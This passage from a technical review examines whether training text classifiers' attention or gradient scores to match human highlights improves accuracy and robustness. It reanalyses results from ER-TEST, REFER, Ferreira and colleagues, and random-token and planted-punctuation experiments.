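ER-TEST compares all three sources of rationales on the same tasks. Joshi and colleagues used BigBird, a Transformer that accepts inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. They trained it on SST review sentences and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and the full-length film reviews in the Movies dataset. They also trained it for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For NLI, they trained on e-SNLI, which consists of image captions, and tested on MNLI, which covers speech and writing on many topics. They weighted the rationale loss and the task loss equally and averaged each result over three training runs.

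Joshi and colleagues used gradient times input, final-layer attention and UNIREX as extractors. They trained UNIREX only to predict labels and match human highlights, leaving out its faithfulness losses because those required too much computation. Training therefore did not directly push the classifier to use the words that the extractor marked.

Before comparing scores with highlights, Joshi and colleagues multiplied each score by 100 and applied a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Scores of −0.05, 0 and 0.05 become 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. The target is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other, so an unhighlighted word has to score below zero to come close to its target. With gradient times input, the loss therefore trains the classifier to treat unhighlighted words as slight evidence against the correct label rather than to ignore them.

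Attention weights can't be negative, so the same conversion never gives them a value below 0.5. It turns a weight of 0.05, the average in a 20-token sentence, into 0.993. The loss therefore hardly distinguishes a weight of 0.05 from one of 0.5, and it constrains attention less than one would expect from its formula.

Joshi and colleagues tested six losses. The table applies their formulas to four invented scores after conversion: 0.2 for "plot", 0.7 for "drags", 0.6 for "acting" and 0.9 for "superb". In this example, a human has highlighted the last two words.

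| Loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Average distance from the target | 0.350 |
| Squared error | Average squared distance from the target | 0.175 |
| Huber loss | Half the squared error for small distances, linear for large ones | 0.088 |
| Cross-entropy | Negative logarithm of the scores of highlighted words, divided by the number of words | 0.154 |
| KL divergence | Difference between two distributions | 0.154 |
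| Order loss | Squared relative shortfall of highlighted words that score below the highest unmarked word | 0.020 |

The Huber loss becomes linear only at distances above 1, which never occur with converted scores, so here it equals half the squared error. The published formulas for cross-entropy and KL divergence give identical values for yes-or-no highlights. However, the two losses led to quite different accuracy, so the code probably calculated at least one of them differently from its published formula.

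### Accuracy on unseen datasets

The next table shows results with absolute error, the best loss overall for sentiment. It gives accuracy for the sentiment datasets and F1 for the NLI datasets, with the standard deviation across runs. The classifiers were trained on SST and e-SNLI, not on the other datasets.

| Guided extractor | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
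| None | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
| Gradient times input | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 1.0 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
| Attention | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 76.9 ± 0.9 | 50.3 ± 3.1 |
| UNIREX | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 90.2 ± 1.2 | 92.1 ± 1.6 | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 73.3 ± 1.2 | 44.2 ± 0.9 |

On SST, the rationale loss made almost no difference to accuracy. On the three unseen sentiment datasets, attention and gradient times input both improved accuracy throughout, while UNIREX helped only on Movies. On MNLI, gradient times input did best and UNIREX did slightly worse than ordinary training.

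The gains on Movies are the largest for sentiment but also the least certain, because ordinary training produced very uneven results there. Two runs at about 94% and one at about 82% would give the reported mean and standard deviation, in which case the rationale loss may mainly have prevented an occasional bad run. In an earlier version of the paper, Joshi and colleagues mark the gain from gradient times input on Movies as statistically significant, but applying their t-test to the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.15, above their threshold of 0.05. Every method was also compared with the same three ordinary runs, so one unlucky run would make every method look better.

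The choice of loss affected some extractors much more than others. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the six losses.

| Guided extractor | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Gradient times input | 89.5–92.0 | 88.0–94.6 | 84.5–95.5 | 46.6–55.3 |
| Attention | 91.4–92.2 | 93.9–94.8 | 94.8–96.7 | 48.6–51.3 |
| UNIREX | 85.1–90.2 | 82.3–93.4 | 74.7–94.5 | 40.9–47.0 |

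Training attention to match human rationales beat ordinary training on every unseen dataset with every loss. This consistency is better evidence than any single gain, although the comparisons share a baseline. Gradient times input had the highest scores on MNLI, but no loss worked well for it on both MNLI and Movies. The order loss produced its best result on MNLI and its worst on Movies.

These results are weak evidence about learned extractors in general. Joshi and colleagues suggest that UNIREX may have done badly because they left out the faithfulness losses. They also don't specify whether the extractor shared an encoder with the classifier. The results suggest it did, because F1 on e-SNLI fell by 1.5 to 7.1 points with each of the six losses. With separate encoders, the rationale loss could have affected the classifier only by changing when training stopped, since the stopping rule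 used the combined loss. A shared encoder would have had to learn which words people highlight as well as the task.

### Contrast sets and functional tests

A contrast set pairs an original text with slightly altered versions, most of which have a different correct label. For example, changing "superb" to "dreadful" in a short review reverses its sentiment. A classifier that relies on the reviewer's name would give both versions the same label. Contrast consistency is the share of texts for which the classifier labels the original and every altered version correctly.

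On contrast sets for IMDb film reviews, Joshi and colleagues found a consistency of 73.9% with ordinary training. Training to match human rationales with an absolute-error loss raised it to 81.5% for gradient times input, 81.3% for attention and 76.3% for UNIREX. Attention again varied least across the six losses, from 78.5% to 81.8%. UNIREX fell to 29.3% with cross-entropy, and the standard deviation was 33 points, so at least one of its three runs probably failed altogether.

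The NLI contrast sets were much harder. With absolute error, accuracy on the altered sentence pairs rose from 43.7% to 52.0% for gradient times input, 52.5% for attention and 54.5% for UNIREX. But consistency hardly changed, going from 16.8% to 17.5%, 18.0% and 16.5% respectively, so the classifiers didn't become much better at telling the altered pairs from the originals.

Functional tests use artificial texts that each check one ability, such as coping with typos or understanding "not". Joshi and colleagues report failure rates for gradient times input. With absolute error, the failure rate on negative statements that become positive fell from 59.7% to 37.5%, but the rate on positive statements that become negative, with distracting text added, rose from 32.2% to 35.0%. The failure rate for single typos stayed at 2.6%. In the NLI tests, the failure rate fell from 50.9% to 9.8% for negated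 second sentences but rose from 71.7% to 84.6% for antonyms. The classifiers seem to have improved at particular constructions, though some of these figures varied greatly between runs.

Averaged over all the functional tests, models trained with gradient times input failed less often than ordinarily trained models on both tasks. Attention had mixed results, and UNIREX did worse than ordinary training. These averages use failure rates rescaled on each test from 0 for the best model to 1 for the worst. They may therefore give too much weight to differences that hardly matter, since a test on which the models fail between 0.5% and 1% of the time counts as much as one on which they fail between 37% and 63% of the time.

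### Word lists instead of individual highlights

Highlighting thousands of texts by hand takes a lot of work, so Joshi and colleagues also built rationales automatically from two published lists of sentiment words, which together contain about 170,000 words and phrases. Any listed word in a sentence counted as highlighted, and 93% of the SST training sentences contained at least one.

With absolute error and gradient times input, the lists gave 95.8% accuracy on Movies and 83.5% consistency on the IMDb contrast sets, compared with 95.5% and 81.5% for individual highlights. With attention, the lists did worse than highlights on Movies (94.3% against 96.2%) but better on the contrast sets (83.5% against 81.3%). Most of the benefit on these tests therefore doesn't depend on people explaining individual labels. A general list of words that express sentiment seems to be enough. The lists were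 less useful on the functional tests, where only attention with absolute error had a lower average failure rate than ordinary training.

A list can also name words that a classifier should ignore. Hate speech classifiers often react to words such as "Muslim" or "gay" even in harmless posts. Joshi and colleagues counted group names as unimportant and every other word as important, and applied the loss to gradient times input. To measure bias, they took the gap between the false alarm rate in posts that mention each group and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. On posts from the forum used in training, this total was 1.11 with ordinary training, 1.39 with absolute error, 2.18 with squared error and 0.56 with the order loss.

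Of the five losses tested, only the order loss reduced the bias, and it did so on all three hate speech datasets. On one unseen dataset it also raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.8%. The losses that increased the bias require every ordinary word, including "the" and "of", to score high. The order loss requires only that group names score lower than other words, which is much closer to what the researchers wanted. A rationale loss can thus make a known fault worse if its targets include requirements that the researchers did not intend.

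### Fewer highlights and less annotation time

In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues used gradient times input with absolute error and provided highlights for only some of the SST training sentences. When they chose the sentences at random, accuracy on Movies was 92.4% with highlights for 5% of the sentences, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them. A steady effect from the highlights should not make accuracy fall and then rise as their number grows.

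Choosing sentences on which an ordinary classifier's highest importance scores were unusually low gave higher accuracy: 96.5% with highlights for 5% of sentences, 95.3% with 15% and 93.5% with 50%. Joshi and colleagues made sure at least a third of the examples in every training batch had highlights. With highlights for only 5% of sentences, training probably repeated the same few sentences very often, so the comparison mixes the effect of the number of highlights with the effect of how often the classifier saw each one.

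Joshi and colleagues also measured whether annotators' time is better spent on highlights or on new labels. Paid annotators needed an average of 141 seconds to label a sentence, 110 seconds to highlight one whose label they already knew, and 263 seconds to do both. Starting with 1,000 labelled sentences, the researchers found that 30 minutes of highlighting, enough for about 16 sentences, improved accuracy on unseen datasets about as much as 24 hours of labelling, enough for 615.

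Such a large effect from 16 sentences would be surprising, and the contrast-set results show that the measurements are unstable. Adding four labelled sentences to the original 1,000 lowered IMDb consistency from 71.8% to 68.2%, which is very unlikely to be a real effect of the added sentences. On the same test, 30 minutes of highlighting gave 72.2%, 48 hours of labelling gave 77.1%, and 48 hours spent on both gave 78.7%. Highlights may be useful when time is very short, but with more time these results favour adding new labelled texts, with or without highlights.

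### Sending the loss back through the selection

In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) try to fix a weakness in UNIREX, whose faithfulness losses can't train the extractor because selecting words has no useful gradient. REFER estimates a gradient by selecting words twice, once with the current scores and once after moving the scores in the direction that should lower the loss.

Suppose the extractor keeps two words and scores "superb" 0.50, "drags" 0.45, "acting" 0.40 and "plot" 0.10, so it selects "superb" and "drags". The classifier's loss would fall if "acting" replaced "drags", so the method temporarily raises "acting" to 0.70 and lowers "drags" to 0.25, which changes the selection to "superb" and "acting". Training then uses the difference between the two selections to lower the score of "drags" and raise that of "acting". REFER adds random noise to the scores in both selections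 and chooses the size of the temporary change automatically.

This gives the extractor information about the classifier even though the two have separate encoders. The table compares REFER, also built on BigBird, when trained on e-SNLI with and without the rationale losses. Here those losses include comprehensiveness and sufficiency as well as agreement with human rationales. HANS contains sentence pairs designed to catch classifiers that assume one sentence follows from another because it uses the same words.

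| Test data | Accuracy without / with | Comprehensiveness without / with | Sufficiency without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.47 / 90.33 | 0.243 / 0.329 | 0.205 / 0.059 |
| MNLI | 74.65 / 74.10 | 0.212 / 0.310 | 0.206 / 0.109 |
| HANS | 67.09 / 66.06 | 0.272 / 0.320 | 0.305 / 0.071 |
| 50 MNLI pairs with highlights | 76.00 / 78.00 | 0.224 / 0.315 | 0.249 / 0.100 |
| MNLI contrast pairs, new label | 82.66 / 82.11 | 0.210 / 0.321 | 0.226 / 0.091 |
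| MNLI contrast pairs, same label | 88.72 / 88.37 | 0.249 / 0.329 | 0.201 / 0.050 |

The faithfulness scores improved on every test, with higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency, as expected when the training loss includes them. Accuracy fell slightly on five of the six tests. It rose two points on the other, but that test has only 50 sentence pairs, so the gain is one extra correct answer. The result on HANS is the most disappointing, because a classifier that had learned to use the words people consider relevant should be harder to mislead with words the two sentences share.

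These figures also cast doubt on the NLI gains in ER-TEST. Without rationale losses, REFER's classifier had an F1 score of 90.5 on e-SNLI and 74.8 on MNLI. ER-TEST's ordinary classifier, based on the same version of BigBird, scored 76.2 and 46.2. The reason for this gap is unclear, but even the best NLI classifier in ER-TEST scored far below REFER's. The rationale loss may have helped in ER-TEST because the classifier had learned the task poorly, and a better-trained one had little to gain.

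Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also compare REFER with the results Chan and colleagues published for UNIREX and for an ordinary classifier. "Human highlights only" means the training loss had no comprehensiveness or sufficiency terms.

| Model | e-SNLI, F1 | CoS-E, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.8 | 63.6 |
| UNIREX, separate encoders, human highlights only | 90.8 | 64.1 |
| UNIREX, separate encoders, all losses | 90.5 | 62.5 |
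| UNIREX, shared encoder, all losses | 90.6 | 62.1 |
| REFER, human highlights only | 87.8 | 61.4 |
| REFER, all losses | 91.1 | 64.2 |

UNIREX with separate encoders and only human highlights did about as well as the ordinary classifier. This is expected, since the loss on the highlights could not affect the classifier. REFER with all its losses scored highest on both datasets, but it beat an ordinary classifier by less than one point, and the comparison mixes results from two research groups.

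REFER lost three points on e-SNLI when it used only human highlights. The paper's introduction suggests that the classifier read only the words the extractor selected. If so, training the extractor to imitate people also changed which words the classifier could use. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini report that task performance fell as they provided human highlights for a larger share of the training examples. They suggest that the classifier had to learn from the highlights instead of from repetitive patterns in the data. Relying on such patterns can raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it on other data, but REFER's results on other datasets show no gain that would offset the loss.

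### Supervising attention across more models and tasks

Attention gave the steadiest gains in ER-TEST, but those experiments covered one model and two main tasks. Other work has produced mixed results. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports that, by supervising attention, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2022) improved NLI accuracy on both familiar data and data from other sources. In a study by Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022), highlights raised accuracy by 0.4% to 3% on three tasks. Kozlova and colleagues (2024), who used eye-tracking data instead of highlights, mostly found no improvement.

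The paper's own experiments add a loss on final-layer attention to four models of similar size, BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo. BERT and ModernBERT read in both directions, while each position in Pythia and GPT-Neo can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The experiments use six datasets in 14 versions, with three training runs for each combination of model and version. The result is a ratio,

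F1 with the attention loss / F1 without it

so a value above 1 means that the highlights helped.

The average ratio was above 1 in six of the 14 versions for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo, a total of 27 out of 56 combinations. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above 1 in ten of the 56 and entirely below 1 in six. The intervals are rough because each is based on three runs, but they don't support a general expectation that supervising attention improves accuracy.

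The table shows the ratio for some of the datasets, with the original F1 score in brackets. For HateXplain, a hate speech dataset with several annotators per post, one version counts a word as part of the rationale if any annotator highlighted it, and the other only if all of them did.

| Task | BERT | ModernBERT | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument detection, familiar topics | 1.01 (0.808) | 1.01 (0.733) | 0.93 (0.741) | 0.99 (0.677) |
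| Argument detection, new topics | 1.14 (0.692) | 0.97 (0.702) | 0.93 (0.712) | 0.97 (0.674) |
| SST (review sentences) | 1.00 (0.898) | 1.03 (0.748) | 1.00 (0.864) | 1.00 (0.676) |
| HateXplain, any annotator | 1.01 (0.660) | 1.22 (0.499) | 1.07 (0.582) | 1.02 (0.542) |
| HateXplain, all annotators | 0.99 (0.673) | 1.14 (0.547) | 1.03 (0.621) | 1.02 (0.541) |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 1.00 (0.894) | 0.98 (0.807) | 1.00 (0.860) | 0.99 (0.706) |

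The clearest success was in BERT's detection of arguments about topics that did not appear in training. Its F1 score rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.82 it reached on familiar topics. Researchers hope for this kind of improvement because human highlights may direct a classifier away from words that belong to one topic. But the same highlights lowered the average score of the other three models. Two of these process text from left to right, but the third, ModernBERT, processes it in both directions as BERT does, so direction can't be the whole explanation.

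ModernBERT's 22% gain on HateXplain brought its F1 from 0.50 to about 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without highlights. On e-SNLI, three of the four models already scored above 0.80, and none gained anything. Highlights may therefore help most when a classifier has learned little from the labels, as the comparison between ER-TEST and REFER also suggested. But a low starting score isn't enough, since GPT-Neo scored low on many tasks and none of its gains was consistent between runs.

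On HateXplain, words highlighted by at least one annotator helped slightly more than words that all annotators agreed on, except with GPT-Neo, where the ratio was the same. Disagreement between annotators is therefore not a good reason to discard highlights. The attention loss did not reliably make classifiers more stable. After supervision, BERT models trained from different starting values agreed with each other more often on ten of the 14 task versions, and Pythia models did so on eight.

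*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* found no reliable relationship between the sufficiency of a dataset's human highlights and the gain from training on them with the attention loss. Sufficiency measures how well the marked words alone support the correct label. It might be expected to predict which datasets have highlights worth training on, since words that support the label on their own should be good evidence to learn from. For BERT, the rank correlation between sufficiency score and gain was −0.49, which has the expected sign because lower scores are better. But with only six datasets, the p-value was 0.33, and the correlations for the other models were weak or absent.

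For individual texts, the relationship even seemed to reverse with some models. BERT and GPT-Neo labelled texts with very high sufficiency scores correctly more often than texts with very low ones. The way the score is calculated partly explains this. The score here is a difference in the probability of the correct class, so it can exceed 0.5 only if the full-text probability does, which means the classifier got the label right. A score below −0.5 requires a full-text probability under 0.5, which in a two-class task means the classifier got the label wrong. A high score can therefore reflect a correct prediction as much as a poor highlight, and it does little to show whether a set of human highlights will improve a classifier.

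## What the rationale loss changes inside the classifier

Researchers usually explain the accuracy gains from explanation regularisation by saying that the classifier now relies more on the words people highlighted. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by training classifiers with one guided extractor, then examining them with other extractors not used in training. If a classifier now relies more on the highlighted words, the other extractors should show it too. If only the guided extractor's scores have moved, training has reduced the rationale loss without changing which words the classifier uses.

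### Examining the classifier with other extractors

Ferreira and colleagues used a set-up close to ER-TEST's, with BigBird classifiers, SST review sentences for training and absolute error as the rationale loss, but they trained 15 classifiers for each condition rather than three. They guided final-layer attention, attention rollout or gradient times input, and used ALTI and DecompX only to examine the results. ALTI and DecompX were reasonable choices for this because they gave the most faithful scores in deletion tests on the ordinary classifier.

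The measure of agreement with human highlights is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen highlighted word scores higher than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 50 out of 100. Suppose the four-word review "plot drags acting superb" has attention weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, and the last two words are highlighted. "Superb" scores higher than both unhighlighted words, while "acting" ties with "plot" and scores lower than "drags". The AUC is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5.

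The table shows AUC on SST. DecompX appears twice because its scores can include or leave out the classification head.

| Guided extractor | Attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
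| Gradient times input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

Guiding attention more than doubled its agreement with people, from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement barely changed for DecompX with the classification head (58.4 against 58.5) or for gradient times input. In a layer-by-layer comparison, only the top layer had changed. The pattern was similar on 50 Yelp reviews that Ferreira and colleagues annotated themselves, where attention rose from 51.9 to 69.7 and DecompX with the head went from 59.5 to 59.1.

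ALTI is a partial exception. Its rise from 59.0 to 64.5 is too large to be variation between runs, since the standard deviations were 2.8 and 2.4 over 15 runs each. But ALTI's scores depend partly on the final layer's attention weights, so some of the rise may reflect the changes training made to those weights.

The other two guided extractors barely raised even their own scores, from 50.7 to 53.8 for gradient times input and from 27.9 to 28.7 for rollout. Any effect these losses had on accuracy can't have come from bringing the classifier's reasons much closer to the human ones.

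The accuracy gains were small in any case. The next table gives F1 for the same classifiers, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Guided extractor | SST | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Attention | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
| Rollout | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.5 |
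| Gradient times input | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 84.3 ± 0.9 |

ER-TEST reported a gain of 5.7 points on Movies from guiding gradient times input, but with 15 runs the gain is 0.1. Attention did best on Movies and Yelp, but much of its gain came from fewer bad runs. Its standard deviation on Movies was 2.4, compared with 4.4 for ordinary training. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that one merit of the rationale loss is making training less likely to produce a classifier that generalises poorly. The classifier could improve in this way without using different words.

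### Why one layer is easy to satisfy

A classifier can satisfy a loss on final-layer attention by moving information between positions before the final layer. Suppose a text has three positions, the classification token, "Marsh" and "superb", and the classifier relies on "Marsh", the reviewer's name. In the lower layer, the position of "superb" gives 80% of its attention to "Marsh". In the final layer, the classification token gives all of its attention to "superb". The final-layer rationale is perfect, with a score of 1 for "superb" and 0 for "Marsh", although the vector at "superb" contains information about the name.

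Rollout gives a different answer. Once half of each row goes to the position itself, the "superb" position draws 0.4 from "Marsh" and 0.6 from its own word, and the classification token gives "superb" a weight of 0.5. If the classification token drew on neither word in the lower layer, the scores are

"Marsh" = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

"superb" = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

Lowering the score for "Marsh" without also lowering the score for "superb" requires changing the lower layer. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point with derivatives. The gradient of a rollout score has a term for the attention weights of every layer below, which the gradient of a final-layer score lacks. A loss on final-layer attention can still adjust the lower layers, but it does not directly penalize them for mixing in other words. The BiLSTMs whose attention hid their use of gender words had also learned to mix those words into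 the representations of other words.

The attention loss is also easy to satisfy because Ferreira and colleagues multiply the attention weights by 100 and apply a softmax before comparing them with the highlights, which greatly exaggerates small differences. Take four words with weights of 0.225, 0.225, 0.275 and 0.275, the last two highlighted. The softmax turns these into 0.003, 0.003, 0.497 and 0.497, almost exactly the target of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The loss can therefore be almost zero while 45% of the classifier's attention is still on the unhighlighted words. They don't apply this conversion to rollout, so the two methods differ in more than whether they cover a single layer or the whole network.

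Gradient times input has the opposite problem, a target it can't reach. Ferreira and colleagues rescale the scores for a text so that their squares add up to one, but the target is 1 for every highlighted word. In a 25-word sentence with 11 highlighted words, the best the classifier can do is give each of those words a score of 1/√11, or 0.30, and the average error is then

(11 − √11) / 25 = 0.31

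Training on the rationale loss alone reduced it to 0.349, close to this limit. Reaching the limit requires every highlighted word to have the same score. SST's highlights come from a rule applied to sentiment labels for individual phrases, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports that they cover 46% of the tokens on average. A classifier that reaches the limit must therefore depend on "the" as much as on "superb" whenever both are in a highlighted phrase.

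This may partly explain why joint training left the whole-network losses so high. Rollout's rationale loss was 0.064 after joint training, twice the 0.032 it reached when trained alone. When Ferreira and colleagues raised the weight λ as far as 100, the rationale loss fell to about 0.032, but the task loss rose, more for rollout than for attention.

### Forcing the classifier to match the highlights

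Ferreira and colleagues then made a low rationale loss compulsory. They first trained on the rationale loss alone to find out how low it could go, then minimised the task loss under the condition

rationale loss ≤ b

with b close to that minimum. In practice, the weight on the rationale loss adjusts during training to enforce the bound. They kept a classifier only if its rationale loss on held-out data was less than 10% above the bound. The table gives AUC on SST, then F1.

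| Guided extractor | Its own AUC | DecompX with head | DecompX without head | F1, SST | F1, Movies | F1, Yelp | F1, IMDb | F1, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.5 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention | 87.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout | 89.1 | 76.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Gradient times input | 81.5 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

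Attention matched the human highlights even more closely, and DecompX still hardly changed. The gains from joint training also disappeared, so closer agreement with the highlights did not improve accuracy.

Rollout is the clearest case of a classifier changing what it relies on. DecompX without the head rose from 57.5 to 81.3, and every other extractor also rose. On the 50 Yelp reviews it rose only from 60.3 to 67.9, so the change only partly carried over to another kind of text. F1 fell on every dataset.

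Ferreira and colleagues conclude that relying more on plausible words does not seem to be what improves out-of-domain performance. The result counts against the idea that more reliance means more robustness. In the rollout figures, F1 fell by 3.3 points on SST and by 1.4 to 2.5 points on the other four datasets, so the classifier got worse at the task in general, and slightly less so on unfamiliar texts. These figures therefore don't show that relying on plausible words is especially harmful when the data change.

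With gradient times input, the fall was much larger outside SST, from 91.0 to 75.8 on Movies. The standard deviation there was 15.1 points, and only about one run in three kept both losses low, so the researchers trained extra classifiers to get 15 that did. Some of the damage probably comes from unstable training. The experiments also cover only one model and one task, and the bound is very tight. A moderate shift in reliance might help, although Ferreira and colleagues found no correlation across runs between agreement with the highlights and F1 on new data.

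### Random tokens in place of human highlights

If the attention loss mostly doesn't change what the classifier bases its predictions on, the choice of highlighted words may not matter much. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BERT, are you paying attention?* by replacing the human highlights with random ones. For each training text, they picked as many tokens as the person had highlighted, avoiding the highlighted words where possible, and trained final-layer attention towards those tokens.

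The table shows BERT's F1 on film reviews, averaged over three runs. The "attention mass" loss penalises the total attention on words outside the highlight.

| Loss | 500 reviews, human | 500 reviews, random | 1,472 reviews, human | 1,472 reviews, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
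| Squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Order loss | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Without an attention loss, BERT scored 0.74 with 500 reviews and 0.92 with all 1,472. With 500 reviews, every loss in the table improved the score, whichever tokens it used. Human highlights averaged 0.89 and random tokens 0.87, so almost all of the improvement was possible without any annotation. A loss meant to spread attention over the whole text scored 0.73, no better than using no attention loss.

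The comparison with no attention loss is weakened by the choice of learning rates, which Herrewijnen and colleagues searched for separately for each method. The search sometimes went badly. With 100 SST sentences, it gave the BERT model without an attention loss a learning rate of one ten-millionth, hundreds of times lower than for any other method, so that model can hardly have learned anything. The comparison between human and random tokens is more reliable, because the paper lists one learning rate and one loss weight for both.

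On the full SST training set, human highlights were one or two points ahead under four of the five losses and tied under the fifth.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also examined the classifiers with SHAP. On the full SST data, an attention loss based on KL divergence raised attention's AUC from 49 to 83 when it used human highlights, and to 59 when it used random tokens. SHAP's AUC was 64 without an attention loss and 61 with either one. This agrees with the DecompX results, even though SHAP works differently, by altering the input and observing the output.

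### Noise that limits overfitting

Herrewijnen and colleagues think the attention loss works mainly by adding noise to training, which makes it harder for the classifier to memorise its examples. A one-parameter model shows how noise can do this. If the model predicts a target t as w × x, and training adds random noise e with a mean of zero to the input, the average squared error becomes

average of (w(x + e) − t)² = (wx − t)² + w² × variance of e

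The last term is a penalty on large values of w. Noise therefore has the same effect as a standard method for preventing overfitting.

To test the idea, they shuffled the training labels, so the models could reduce the task loss only by memorising. Without an attention loss, BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps, and DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, after about 70. Neither model overfit during the experiment when the attention loss was added, and the curves for human and random tokens looked similar.

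The analogy with noise is loose, though, because the random tokens seem to stay the same for each text throughout training, whereas the noise in the formula changes every time. A fixed second task that competes with the first could also slow memorising. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested both fixed and changing targets on models that answer questions about images. In their main test set, the answers have different frequencies from those in the training data, which penalises a model that guesses from the question alone. One method they tested, HINT, trains gradient-based importance scores for image regions to match human ones.

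| Regions used in training | Accuracy, training set | Accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% |
| Those people considered irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% |
| Random, new in every pass through the data | 71.9% | 48.1% |

Any regions, including the wrong ones, could produce the eight-point gain that had seemed to show that human guidance worked. Training accuracy fell by at least ten points each time, as one would expect if the loss worked by interfering with what the model had memorised. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the regions and added a loss that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. When they applied it to 1% of the training data, accuracy was 48.9%. On a dataset where the answer frequencies stay the same between training and test, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

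The noise explanation also accounts for much of the evidence on text. It fits with gains that are largest when training data are scarce, show up as fewer bad runs, and don't depend on whether the rationales from other extractors change. It can't explain a case where human highlights help but random tokens don't.

### Planted punctuation

Herrewijnen and colleagues found such a case by planting a false cue in a quarter, half or three quarters of 500 film reviews. They changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in negative ones. They then tested the classifiers on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the cue flipped, with question marks in positive reviews and exclamation marks in negative ones. A classifier that ignored punctuation would do equally well on both tests.

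The table shows BERT's F1 with squared error as the attention loss.

| Training reviews with the cue | Test | No attention loss | Human highlights | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Flipped | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 25% | Unaltered | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 50% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 50% | Unaltered | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 75% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Unaltered | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

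With the cue in 25% of the reviews, human highlights raised F1 on the flipped test from 0.07 to 0.27, while random tokens reached 0.09. The classifier still relied mostly on punctuation, or it would have scored about 0.90. The gain on unaltered reviews was more impressive. With the cue in 75% of the reviews, human highlights raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.83 and random tokens made almost no difference, so the highlights helped the classifier learn much more about sentiment from the same reviews.

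The random tokens never included exclamation or question marks, so both kinds of target drew attention away from the cue. The advantage of the human highlights therefore probably comes from the words they drew attention to.

Squared error gave the most favourable result of the five losses on the flipped test at 25%. Attention mass gave 0.23 with human highlights and 0.11 with random tokens, and the other three gave 0.11 or less with either. On unaltered reviews at 75%, human highlights did better than random tokens with four of the five losses. The cue misled DeBERTa less often than BERT, and DeBERTa's results were mixed. At 25%, absolute error gave 0.73 with human highlights and 0.52 with random tokens, but the order loss gave 0.71 and 0.74. Each condition had only three runs, and the published standard deviations for BERT with human highlights are identical at all three planting levels,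 which looks like a copying error.

### A change that the extractors miss

SHAP did not detect the change in BERT's behaviour. With squared error at 25%, SHAP's AUC was 59 without an attention loss, 58 with human highlights and 56 with random tokens. An auditor with only the SHAP scores would have concluded that the highlights had no effect.

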